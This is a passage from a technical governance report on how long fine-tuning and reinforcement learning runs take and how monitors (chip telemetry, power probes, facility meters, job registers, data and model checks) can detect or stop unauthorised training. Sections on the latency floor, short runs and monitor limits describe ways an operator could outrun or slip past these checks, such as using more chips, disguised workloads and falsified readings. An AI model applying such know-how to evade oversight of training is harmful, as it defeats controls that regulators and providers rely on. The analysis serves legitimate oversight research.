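*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how batch size affects LoRA. Lee and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter model once through 100,000 mathematics examples, trying several learning rates for each batch size. Batch size alone changed the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by more than 10%. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, although Thinking Machines Lab had advised that smaller batches were better for LoRA.

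The best batch size hardly changed when Lee and Lee used a 13-billion-parameter model or a larger adapter, but it did change with the amount of data. In tests with 25,000 to 200,000 examples, larger datasets allowed larger batches. Lee and Lee also analysed a much simpler mathematical model, in which a standard estimate of the useful batch size grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

If that held for real models, someone with twice the data could use twice the batch size and twice the chips, and finish in about the same time. Large jobs would then be the easiest to speed up. Lee and Lee's experiments give some support to this, but they do not establish an exact proportion and used models much smaller than the one in the benchmark.

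### The latency floor

Some work has to happen in order, however many chips are available. Each step begins with the weights that the previous step produced. Within a step, each layer has to wait for the one next to it, first in the forward pass and then in the backward pass. A run can therefore never be shorter than

**number of steps × minimum time per step**

and the minimum time per step is at least twice the number of layers multiplied by the shortest time a layer can take.

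Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this reasoning to find the largest training run that anyone could complete in three months. They estimate that, with current technology, moving data starts to reduce utilisation significantly in runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. They find a "latency wall" at around 10³¹ FLOP, beyond which no number of chips could finish a run in that time.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than that. The billion-token run on a 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than 20 million times less than the lower figure. The floor itself shows how far an operator could compress a fine-tuning job, which the two limits do not show because they assume a three-month run.

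Take two passes through 5,000 examples. With batches of 8, that is 1,250 steps. If the model has 80 layers and each takes at least 20 microseconds in each direction (an assumed figure), the floor is

1,250 × 2 × 80 × 0.00002 seconds = 4 seconds.

With batches of 64, the minimum run time would be half a second. Even if the assumed time per layer were ten times too low, the minimum would be well under a minute, which leaves people no useful time to respond.

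Real runs are slower than this, partly because the server's ordinary processor has to send the AI chips many small instructions. When each chip has only a little arithmetic to do, it can finish before the next instruction arrives. NVIDIA reduced the delay by recording the instructions for each layer and sending them as a single package. This made the fine-tuning test 2.4 times faster on 36 GB200s and 6.6 times faster on 576, which suggests that inefficient software caused much of the apparent limit on large installations.

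### A shorter run is a bigger one

An operator who wants to leave less time for intervention needs more chips at once. Firmus measured what that does to electricity use:

| H100 chips | Run length | Average power | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.1 minutes | 6.7 kW | 3.3 kWh |
| 64 | 5.4 minutes | 63 kW | 5.7 kWh |
| 512 | 2.1 minutes | 363 kW | 12.7 kWh |

The fastest run draws 54 times as much power as the slowest, but uses only four times as much energy because it ends sooner. Chip-hours on the GB300 rise by a similar factor, from 0.75 to 3.4. The fast run would therefore barely show up in a record of the total computing a customer has used, but would show up clearly in a record of how many chips the customer held at one time.

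A fast run is also hard to spread across several cloud providers. Even the benchmark's small adapter produces 0.22 gigabytes of traffic per copy at each step, which would take nearly two seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator needs chips in one place with fast links between them, so a single provider would see the whole booking. Oracle submitted results from its own cloud on 8, 32, 72 and 512 GB300s, and customers rent clusters of these sizes for ordinary work, so the booking alone would not be suspicious.

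An operator running a small job has little reason to accept the larger footprint. The automatic system imagined in the first section needs two minutes to detect a run and shut it down. If the adapter becomes usable only at the end, the system can stop the benchmark run on 8 or 32 GB300s but not on 64. If a person has to make the decision, even the run on 8 finishes too quickly to be stopped.

The choice matters more for a job of a billion tokens. On eight GB300s the job would take nearly five hours, so the imaginary company with a total delay of 2 hours 40 minutes could stop it. If the operator rented 32 chips instead, the job would take about two hours and finish before the company could stop it. An order for 32 chips is still small for a cloud provider and would be unlikely to attract attention by itself.

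## Why does reinforcement learning take longer than training on examples?

Reinforcement learning can take more than a hundred times as long as supervised fine-tuning, even with the same model and hardware. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports times for both methods with a 3-billion-parameter model on part of a single H100. Supervised fine-tuning took under ten minutes per dataset, while reinforcement learning took between 20 hours and three days.

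The gap is often smaller. Wang and colleagues' supervised runs took one or two hours on four H200s, while their RL runs of 100 steps took about seven hours. They stopped the RL runs at a fixed budget without waiting for the models to finish improving.

Most of the extra time goes on generating rollouts.

### The four parts of a step

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide an RL step into four timed parts:

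1. **Rollouts.** The current model attempts each task in the batch several times. Wang and colleagues used 128 tasks and up to 32 attempts at each, so one step could need 4,096 rollouts.
2. **Scoring.** A program checks each answer or runs the code that the model wrote. For tasks with no checkable answer, another model acts as judge.
3. **Update.** In the most common method, the software compares each attempt with the average score for the same task and adjusts the weights accordingly.
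4. **Synchronisation.** The system sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

In a synchronous run, each of the four parts of a step waits for the one before it, so the run takes as long as all four parts added together over every step. The system cannot keep reusing its first rollouts, because each update changes how the model behaves and what it still has to learn.

### Why generating text is slow

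Supervised training uses text that already exists, so the chips can work on all its tokens at once. When the model generates text, it has to produce the tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it.

Generating a long answer takes a model much longer than training on it. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, an H100 at 35% utilisation takes between four and five seconds to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a 32,000-token text. Generating the same text at 100 tokens a second takes 320 seconds.

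Generation speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory, because the chip has to read all the active weights for every token. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, and an H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second. A single rollout therefore cannot go faster than about 210 tokens a second. Software can raise this limit somewhat by predicting several tokens ahead and checking them together.

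Once a chip has read the weights, it can use them to add one token to each of many rollouts at once. This greatly increases total output, but no single rollout finishes sooner.

Splitting the model across several chips speeds up a single rollout, because each chip reads only some of the weights. But the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. With 80 layers and the 20 microseconds per layer assumed earlier, each token takes at least 1.6 milliseconds, so a single rollout can't exceed 625 tokens a second, however many chips are used.

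### One slow rollout holds up the batch

Rollouts, the answers a model generates during training, vary widely in length. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL system built at the Chinese technology company Meituan. In both a public mathematics dataset and the company's own work, the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times the median length. A synchronous system has to wait for the last answer to finish while most of its chips sit idle.

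This gives a lower bound for a synchronous run:

**run length ≥ steps × (longest rollout × time per token + scoring + update)**

Here the update includes sending out the new weights. The bound assumes all rollouts start at once. If they don't all fit in the chips' memory, some have to wait and the run takes longer.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps, which is a realistic number. Suppose the longest rollout in each step has 32,000 tokens, the model generates 100 tokens a second, and everything else takes 100 seconds. Each step then takes 420 seconds, and the run takes about 58 hours.

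| Change to the example | Time per step | Run length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 s | 58 hours |
| Scoring and update take half as long | 370 s | 51 hours |
| Scoring and update take no time | 320 s | 44 hours |
| Each rollout goes twice as fast | 260 s | 36 hours |
| No rollout exceeds 4,096 tokens | 141 s | 20 hours |
| 40 steps instead of 500 | 420 s | 4.7 hours |

Extra chips mostly shorten scoring and updates, so even an unlimited number would leave 44 hours of generation in this example. They can also reduce the number of steps by allowing larger batches, but this helps only up to a certain batch size. The length of the longest rollout depends on the task and on the limit the operator sets. Kim and colleagues capped rollouts at 4,096 tokens for their 4- to 14-billion-parameter models, which makes runs much shorter but rules out very long reasoning.

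The imaginary company from the first section, with its total delay of 2 hours 40 minutes, could stop every run in this table. The public authority needs eight days, so it would be too late to stop any of them unless it acted well before training began.

### Measurements of real steps

Gholipour and colleagues timed the first 60 steps of a synchronous run based on requests to a working AI service. Rollouts took 49% of the average step. The share rose to 58% with a version of the workload that called for longer reasoning. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies that put it at 70% to over 90%, and Hu and colleagues give a range of 50–80%. Differences in answer length probably explain much of this spread.

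Answers can also get longer during a run. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports experiments by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which large models learned to fix software. In one run, the model's tool uses per attempt rose from 20 to 51. In another, a single attempt took 7,500 seconds. If every step had taken that long, 500 steps would have taken about six weeks.

Sometimes the delay comes from scoring the model's attempts. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to write machine-learning programs, which the system must run to score them. Each step used 256 attempts of up to 24,576 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of the maximum length would take about four minutes to generate, but the average synchronous step took 97.0 minutes. Waiting for programs to finish probably accounted for most of the difference, and adding chips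 for the language model would not make a slow program run faster.

### Asynchronous training

An asynchronous run avoids much of this waiting because some chips keep generating and scoring rollouts while others train on the ones that are ready. In *Frontis-MA1*, this cut the average step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes over 40 matched steps, or from about 65 hours to 34 hours in total. Hu and colleagues made training up to 2.12 times faster than a synchronous run without hurting the results.

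The trainer may update the weights several times during a long rollout, so the model risks learning from attempts by an outdated version of itself. Correcting the older version's mistakes may push the current version in the wrong direction, and training can become unstable if the two versions differ too much.

Systems limit this risk by adjusting each token's influence according to how likely the current version would be to produce it, compared with the version that did, and by setting a maximum age for rollouts. Hu and colleagues let several versions of the model generate at the same time, so that each rollout comes from a single version, and limit how many updates old that version can be. Two of the SemiAnalysis runs allowed rollouts up to 16 steps old.

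The age limit sets a new lower bound for a run that keeps all its rollouts. If a rollout can be at most K updates old, no more than K updates can happen while the longest one is in progress. Generation therefore takes at least

**steps × longest rollout × time per token ÷ K**

In the 500-step example, a limit of 16 would reduce this part from 44 hours to just under three. The other work, at 100 seconds per step, would then be the slowest part, taking 14 hours if it still happened one step at a time, but more chips could shorten it.

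Real systems fall well short of this because they also need enough chips to generate all the text. In a SemiAnalysis run with a 235-billion-parameter model, 192 of the 256 H200 chips generated text, and the 64 that did the training still spent 30% of their time waiting. In a run with the open model GLM-5, 256 chips were divided equally between the two jobs, and the training chips spent 74% of their time waiting. Adding generating chips would reduce the waiting, so an operator with many chips gains more from asynchronous training than one with a few.

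Another way to save time is to start more rollouts than necessary and abandon the slowest. The 235-billion-parameter run discarded 60% of its rollouts, mostly for this reason. Hu and colleagues object that the longest rollouts often contain the reasoning most worth learning, so discarding them distorts the training.

Operators can also choose tasks more carefully. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. In the GLM-5 run, the model succeeded at every attempt on 55% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues tried each task a few times first, then spent the remaining attempts on those with mixed results. Their method matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with up to 1.9 times fewer rollouts.

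### How long RL runs last

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, limited their runs to 20 hours for 4-billion-parameter models and 40 hours for 8-billion-parameter ones. They used a cluster of 96 H200s, though each run may not have used all of them. With ordinary task selection, the 4-billion-parameter model reached its best mathematics results after an average of 11.9 hours. Stopping such a run just before the 20-hour limit would therefore usually be too late to prevent the model from reaching those results.

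*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) give the number of chips and the time for each run. The table compares those runs with Ai2's extended run for Olmo 3.

| Source | Model size | Chips | Run length | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 and 8 billion | 4 H200s | 7 hours | 28 |
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 7–8 billion | 4 H200s | 60–72 hours | 240–288 |
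| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reasoning | 7 billion | 32 H100s | 19 hours | 608 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, coding with tools | 32 billion | 256 H100s | 16 hours | 4,096 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reasoning | 32 billion | 256 H100s | 44 hours | 11,264 |
| Ai2's extended Olmo 3 run | 32 billion | 224 chips | 21 days | 113,000 |

The number of steps alone does not reliably indicate how long a run will take. The 44-hour run had 8,000 steps of about 20 seconds each. At 100 tokens a second, that is only enough time to generate 2,000 tokens. The steps must have used much shorter rollouts than those in the 58-hour example, overlapped with one another, or run on a much faster system.

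Khatri and colleagues' 100,000-chip-hour run was on a similar scale to Ai2's. It would take about 16 days on 256 chips, and it trained a model with only 8 billion parameters. They used another 50,000 chip-hours on a larger mixture-of-experts model, and more than 400,000 on the whole study.

RL also works on much larger models. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 320 H200s to train a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active. The first stage of RL began with 2,800 steps on one set of problems, then moved to harder ones. The limit on answer length started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps. If the longest answer in every step had reached the limit, at 100 tokens a second, generation alone would have taken about four days for those 2,800 steps. Two more RL stages followed.

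### How much of training is RL?

Based on Ai2's figures, the 21-day RL run used roughly a tenth as many chip-hours as pretraining, or slightly more, since pretraining did not always use all 1,024 chips. Its share of the computation was probably smaller because RL uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for RL, which is lower than its range for other training.

RL's share of training at leading companies is harder to establish. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the leading developers were concentrating on expanding RL, and credited it with major recent gains. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more computation for RL than for pretraining the base model. That is a second-hand account of one model. Epoch AI's *How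 persistent is the inference cost burden* describes data on RL scaling as thin. There is good evidence that RL has grown, but not enough to estimate a typical share.

### A short RL run

RL does not always take longer than supervised training. Raj and colleagues trained their released model with 40 steps of RL, which used 763 chip-hours, compared with about 17,205 for all the supervised stages. The RL run would have taken about three hours on the 256 chips they used for supervised training.

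The run raised the model's accuracy on one benchmark from 51.0% to 85.8%. About 94% of that gain came from the model more often putting its final answer in the format the marking software expected.

Another change was accidental. On tests that asked the model to find answers in passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7% within a few dozen steps. This happened because the scoring did not require the model to use the requested language.

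### Which unauthorised aims would need RL?

An operator would need RL mainly to teach a model a skill when there are no good examples to copy but attempts can be scored reliably. Epoch AI notes that RL can enable a model to do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of computation per answer. A serious effort to teach a difficult new skill would probably take days or weeks.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually enough to change a model's tone, format or preferred language, or which requests it refuses, because the operator can write or collect examples of the desired behaviour. Someone trying to stop such a run may have only minutes.

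A model can also learn a new skill much faster from another model that already has it. Tang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train two smaller models on 100,000 worked solutions from their trillion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 78.4% on their mathematics tests, compared with 72.6% for a version trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1.

If each solution has about 6,400 tokens, roughly the model's average on a set of contest problems, training once on all 100,000 solutions takes about six hours on 16 H100s at 35% utilisation. On 256 H100s at the same utilisation, it takes 23 minutes. The long RL run has to happen only once, and anyone who obtains enough of the resulting solutions can then train another model to gain much of the skill in a few hours or less.

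## How quickly can monitoring recognise a training run?

Sensors in or near a chip can recognise training from about five seconds of readings, which is fast enough for almost every run described so far. Finding out whether a run has permission takes much longer. In a large data centre, even a low error rate would produce thousands of false alarms a day, and someone would have to check them before stopping a customer's job.

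### What training looks like from outside

Training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) both consist mostly of multiplications, but training adds a backward pass and a weight update to the forward pass used in inference. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. An operator can't train a model without using this extra energy.

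Fine-tuning also produces a recognisable pattern of power use. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded chips' power use ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs. The forward pass produces a short burst of high power, and the backward pass a longer, more uneven stretch. When the software saves a checkpoint, most calculation pauses and power drops sharply. That drop is easy to spot, but it may come too late, because a new copy of the model exists at that point.

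Steady inference produces a different power pattern from training. Power rises while the model reads a prompt and falls while it writes the answer, but does not drop to the idle level. Power readings during start-up cannot distinguish training from inference, because both begin with two steady levels of power.

Training also produces a characteristic pattern of memory use on a chip. Memory use climbs soon after the start, as the gradients and the optimiser's running averages take up space, and then levels off because they stay in memory.

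In large runs, many chips calculate together and then exchange results together. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of large clusters may fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. These swings can be detectable far away. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of grid measurements by the American electricity company Dominion contained a cycle from AI training that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. People first mistook it for a fault in the grid's stability.

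Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to recognise because it can spend most of its time generating rollouts, which is inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took more than 95% of the time once answers could reach 32,000 tokens. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) shows that power use differs between generation and training, so a sensor on a chip that alternates between them would have some training to detect. But the SemiAnalysis run used 192 of its 256 chips only for generation, so a sensor on a randomly chosen chip would have had a three in four chance of measuring only inference. The detection studies below list no tests on RL runs, so their accuracy on RL is unknown.

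### Readings from the chip itself

NVIDIA's chips provide readings of their condition through a standard software interface. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, taken once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Collecting the readings does not measurably slow the job.

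The study covers 1,404 recorded runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Only 42 were ordinary LoRA runs, the most common kind of small fine-tuning job, so the study provides weaker evidence about such jobs than its size suggests.

For each stretch of readings, software calculated 166 measures, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A classifier made of 400 decision trees then used these measures to determine whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time with 30-second stretches and 98.15% with five-second ones. It was also over 99% accurate on undisguised jobs run on types of chip absent from its training data.

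The pattern over time matters because a single measure can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. A rule based on that ratio alone would have wrongly flagged all 101.

On the hardest disguised workloads, of kinds the classifier had not met before, accuracy fell to 43–87%.

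The tests used single machines with at most eight chips. The method also depends on readings that nobody has falsified. A cloud provider can have some confidence in the readings it collects, because customers control the software they run but not the provider's machines. An operator who owns the machines could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for tamper-resistant readings, signed so that a regulator can confirm which chip sent them.

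### Sensors the operator does not control

An inspector could measure a chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were not in their classifier's training data. The training runs included LoRA fine-tuning.

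The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip mostly moves data and its power use becomes quieter. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but in practice five seconds may not be enough to catch one. Raj and colleagues' final supervised run took about 17.6 seconds per step, so many five-second recordings of it would have missed the update. The probe also requires physical access to each monitored chip, and probably a continuing presence on site.

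A meter on a whole building's supply is much easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues, who reported the 96% detection rate mentioned in the first section, designed a method for such a meter. It cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency, and looks for one rhythm that persists from frame to frame. It has to track changes in that rhythm because real runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% of those with a slight drift.

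The 96% detection rate is for the largest drift tested, using five minutes of readings and accepting a 1% false-alarm rate. With moderate drift, the method detected every run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

These results come from simulated electricity use. The training part of the simulation follows a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which they based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against recordings from a real facility.

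Against the strongest disguise tested, the method caught 44% of training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and at least 87% within a day. That disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a small model.

For most fine-tuning, a more basic limitation is that the facility meter is designed to detect a change in the building's main activity, and small fine-tuning jobs are part of the expected background. In the simulated building, one dominant job uses 90% of peak AI power. Four smaller training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the other 5%, or 1.25% each. These small jobs run whether or not the dominant job is training, and the alarm threshold is set so that they rarely trigger it.

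In a building with 10,000 similar chips, 1.25% of the power is enough to run about 125 chips. The 16-chip runs in earlier sections would use far less than that. Even Tang and colleagues' RL run on a trillion-parameter model, which used 320 chips, would use only about 3% of the building's power.

A meter on each rack would make a small run a larger share of the measured load. But the training cycle also changes the power draw less when a run uses few chips, because they spend less time waiting for one another. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, the change was only about 0.4%.

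Some large operators also smooth out power swings to protect the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing completely removed the training pulses on one cluster, which would leave a facility meter with little to detect.

### Three thousand false alarms a day

An accuracy of 98.2% sounds high enough to act on. Whether it is depends on how many of the monitored jobs are actually training.

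Suppose a cloud provider runs 100,000 permitted jobs a day that involve no training, plus 100 hidden training jobs, and the classifier judges each job once. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work and correctly flagged 98.9% of training. At those rates:

- permitted jobs cause 100,000 × 0.0306 = 3,060 alarms
- hidden training jobs cause 100 × 0.989 = 99 alarms.

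About 3% of the alarms (99 of 3,159) would be correct, compared with about 97% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. The classifier is the same, but 62% of their test runs were training, while only 0.1% of the jobs in this example are.

If each alarm took half an hour to check, the provider would need about 200 people working eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of the measured rate. The classifier gives a probability, so the provider could raise the level that triggers an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more real training.

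Judging each job repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A monitor that judges each half-minute stretch makes 120 judgements an hour. If its errors were independent, a permitted one-hour job would have a 98% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a continuous monitor still needs a rule for combining its results.

Kimpson and colleagues worked out such a rule for the facility meter. At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute stretch, one meter would raise about three false alarms a day. To reduce this, they compare each stretch with 5,000 simulated stretches without hidden training and calculate

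**p = (1 + number of simulated stretches that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001**

**e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)**

The method multiplies the values of e together as the readings come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 0.1%, however long the meter runs. The lowest possible p is 1/5,001, which gives an e of about 35, so a single five-minute stretch can never trigger an alarm. Two stretches can, because their product can reach about 1,250. Reducing false alarms this way therefore means waiting at least ten minutes instead of five.

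### Training is not the same as a violation

The 3,060 false alarms are cases where the classifier misclassifies other work as training. It would also flag training that is permitted. If the same provider's customers ran another 5,000 permitted fine-tuning jobs a day, the classifier would flag about 4,945 of them. Hidden training would then account for 99 of the 8,104 daily alarms, or 1.2%.

Even with a better sensor, two LoRA runs with the same model, chips, batch size and text lengths would produce almost identical readings, whatever the model learned from the data. Rahman and Tajdari count it as an advantage that their readings reveal nothing about a customer's data or weights, because customers are then more likely to accept the monitoring, but this also means the readings can't show what the training is for.

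If a register of permitted jobs listed which chips are training, when, and on whose authority, software could immediately dismiss the 4,945 alarms that match it. The 3,060 false alarms would remain, because the register would list those jobs as something other than training, and someone would have to find out whether the alarm or the register was wrong.

How useful this is depends on whose machines the run uses:

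- **A developer's fine-tuning service.** The developer already knows that every job is training. It needs to examine the customer and the data, and a power sensor adds almost nothing.
- **A developer's own cluster.** Training on chips with no approved training job is suspicious in itself, so an alarm is useful if the approvals are up to date.
- **Rented cloud chips.** The provider would have to ask customers to declare what they are running.
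- **Privately owned chips.** Nobody outside is in a position to install a sensor or demand a register.
- **A state bound by an agreement.** Inspectors can use both sensors and a register if the agreement provides for them.

Even with a register, an operator might truthfully declare a fine-tuning job as training but lie about its purpose, and detecting the lie requires knowledge of the model or the data. Re-running the job in a trusted data centre could provide that knowledge, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this requires access to code and weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses requiring every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. A model without one would be evidence of a hidden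 run, but inspection would reveal it only after the run had ended.

Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing its declared work, without identifying what else it might be doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single H200. Kimpson recorded the chip's electric current while it was idle and while it served a small language model, then used software to flag anything that differed from those recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within the declared work, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

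An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is running undeclared work, which may not be AI training. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a breach.

The recordings have to cover everything the chip is allowed to do. When Kimpson left out the recording of the model processing prompts, the monitor flagged all prompt processing as undeclared. When the recordings came from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The model had only 168 million parameters, and a company serving many large models to changing numbers of users would need far more recordings.

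A monitor may also raise no alarm because it is broken. With one badly prepared set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Inspectors would need to run known training jobs from time to time to check that the monitor still detects them.

False alarms could also become unmanageable at scale. One every 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 chips would mean about 27,000 a day. But this rate is based on a single alarm on a single chip, so the real rate could be much higher or lower.

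Some rules limit how much computation a training run may use, and electricity readings are a poor guide to that amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a power meter could fail to rule out on an A100 chip. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could do in the same period at its declared number format. The figure is so high because the energy used per operation varies widely, and it can exceed 100% because some formats allow more operations per second than the declared one. With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to about 6%.

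### Detection times against run lengths

The table compares three detection times with the run lengths given in earlier sections. The five-second column uses chip readings. The five-minute column uses a facility meter and applies only if the run is the building's dominant load, which the shorter runs almost never would be. The last column allows a full day, within which monitoring with the facility meter detected at least 87% of runs using the strongest disguise.

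| Run | Length | Left after 5 seconds | Left after 5 minutes | Left after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark LoRA run, 512 GB300s | 24 s | 19 s | Finished | Finished |
| Benchmark LoRA run, 8 GB300s | 5 min 37 s | 5 min 32 s | 37 s | Finished |
| 70 billion parameters, 10 million tokens, 16 H100s | 13 min | 13 min | 8 min | Finished |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 billion tokens, 256 H100s | 63 min | 63 min | 58 min | Finished |
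| 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens, 16 H100s | 21 hours | 21 hours | 21 hours | Finished |
| RL, 500 steps with long rollouts | 58 hours | 58 hours | 58 hours | 34 hours |
| Ai2's extended Olmo 3 run | 21 days | 21 days | 21 days | 20 days |

In the 58-hour RL example, the chips generate text for more than five minutes before the first update, so a sensor might detect nothing unusual until then. This delay hardly matters in a run that long.

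Chip readings are fast enough to detect every run in the table while it is still going, but that may not leave enough time to stop it. Detecting runs within five seconds would cut the imaginary company's total delay from 2 hours 40 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes, but it still couldn't stop any more of the runs in the table.

The automatic system imagined in the first section would gain more from faster detection. If it detected a run in five seconds instead of a minute, it could also stop the 76-second benchmark run on 64 GB300s, but not the 24-second run. At the measured error rate, it would also shut down 3,060 permitted jobs a day in the cloud provider example, even if it used a register to exempt declared training.

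Automatic action is easiest to justify on chips reserved for inference, where nobody has permission to train. Any training there is a violation, although monitoring would still raise some false alarms. On chips that customers rent for fine-tuning, most correct alarms would be for permitted jobs, and without a register of those jobs, identifying the unauthorised ones would take far longer than five seconds.

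## Who can stop a run, and which controls work however short it is?

A check before training starts, or before anyone can take the tuned model away, works as well on a 24-second run as on a 21-day one. Monitoring during the run works only if someone responds before the operator has a usable copy.

Take the imaginary company from earlier sections, but suppose that its delay of 2 hours 40 minutes is only an average. The actual delay varies at random, following the exponential distribution that engineers often use for waiting times. The chance of stopping a run of length L before it ends is then

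**1 − e^(−L ÷ 160 minutes)**

Compare this with a check on the training data that recognises 70% of unauthorised jobs before they start. The 70% is an invented figure.

| Run length | Chance that monitoring stops it | Chance that the data check stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | 0.2% | 70% |
| 13 minutes | 8% | 70% |
| 63 minutes | 33% | 70% |
| 21 hours | over 99.9% | 70% |

The data check does better on any run shorter than about 3 hours 13 minutes. Adding a test of the finished model that also catches 70% would raise the total to 91% if the two missed jobs independently, but they would probably miss some of the same ones.

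### Fine-tuning services

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can check the customer, the data and the finished model.

OpenAI is retiring its fine-tuning service, so it now strictly limits who can start a job. It has shut out both newcomers and organisations that had not used a tuned model in the 60 days before July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Other companies still offer some of the same models, though. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says current customers can keep tuning those two older OpenAI models on Microsoft's service.

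The next check is on the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains that the company's software scans the examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If it finds any above a severity level that customers can't change, the job fails before training begins.

OpenAI also screens training files before a run, and this check too can block harmless customers by mistake. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that the company rejected a file in which OpenAI's own moderation model had found nothing wrong, though one complaint does not establish an error rate.

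After training, the company can test the model before releasing it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes OpenAI's log of a job on GPT-4o mini, one of its smaller models. Training took about 42 minutes. OpenAI's software then tested the model for 13 minutes before letting the customer use it. The customer would still have had to wait for the test if training had taken 24 seconds.

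OpenAI's guide also tells customers to wait until a job succeeds before looking for its checkpoints, so they can't get a partly trained model before the job ends. The guide's example job trained on only 1,700 tokens but took 15 minutes 16 seconds to complete. Most of that time probably went on queueing, starting up and testing. Even a very small job on a service like this can take long enough for an automatic check.

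A safety test can also break down, and withholding the model is the safer response when it does. A customer's post from February 2026, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, includes the log of one such case. Training took 47 minutes, but internal errors interrupted the safety test, and the job failed after the third attempt. The customer got no model, although the log records no breach of OpenAI's rules. Several other customers reported the same problem, which is frustrating for those doing nothing harmful.

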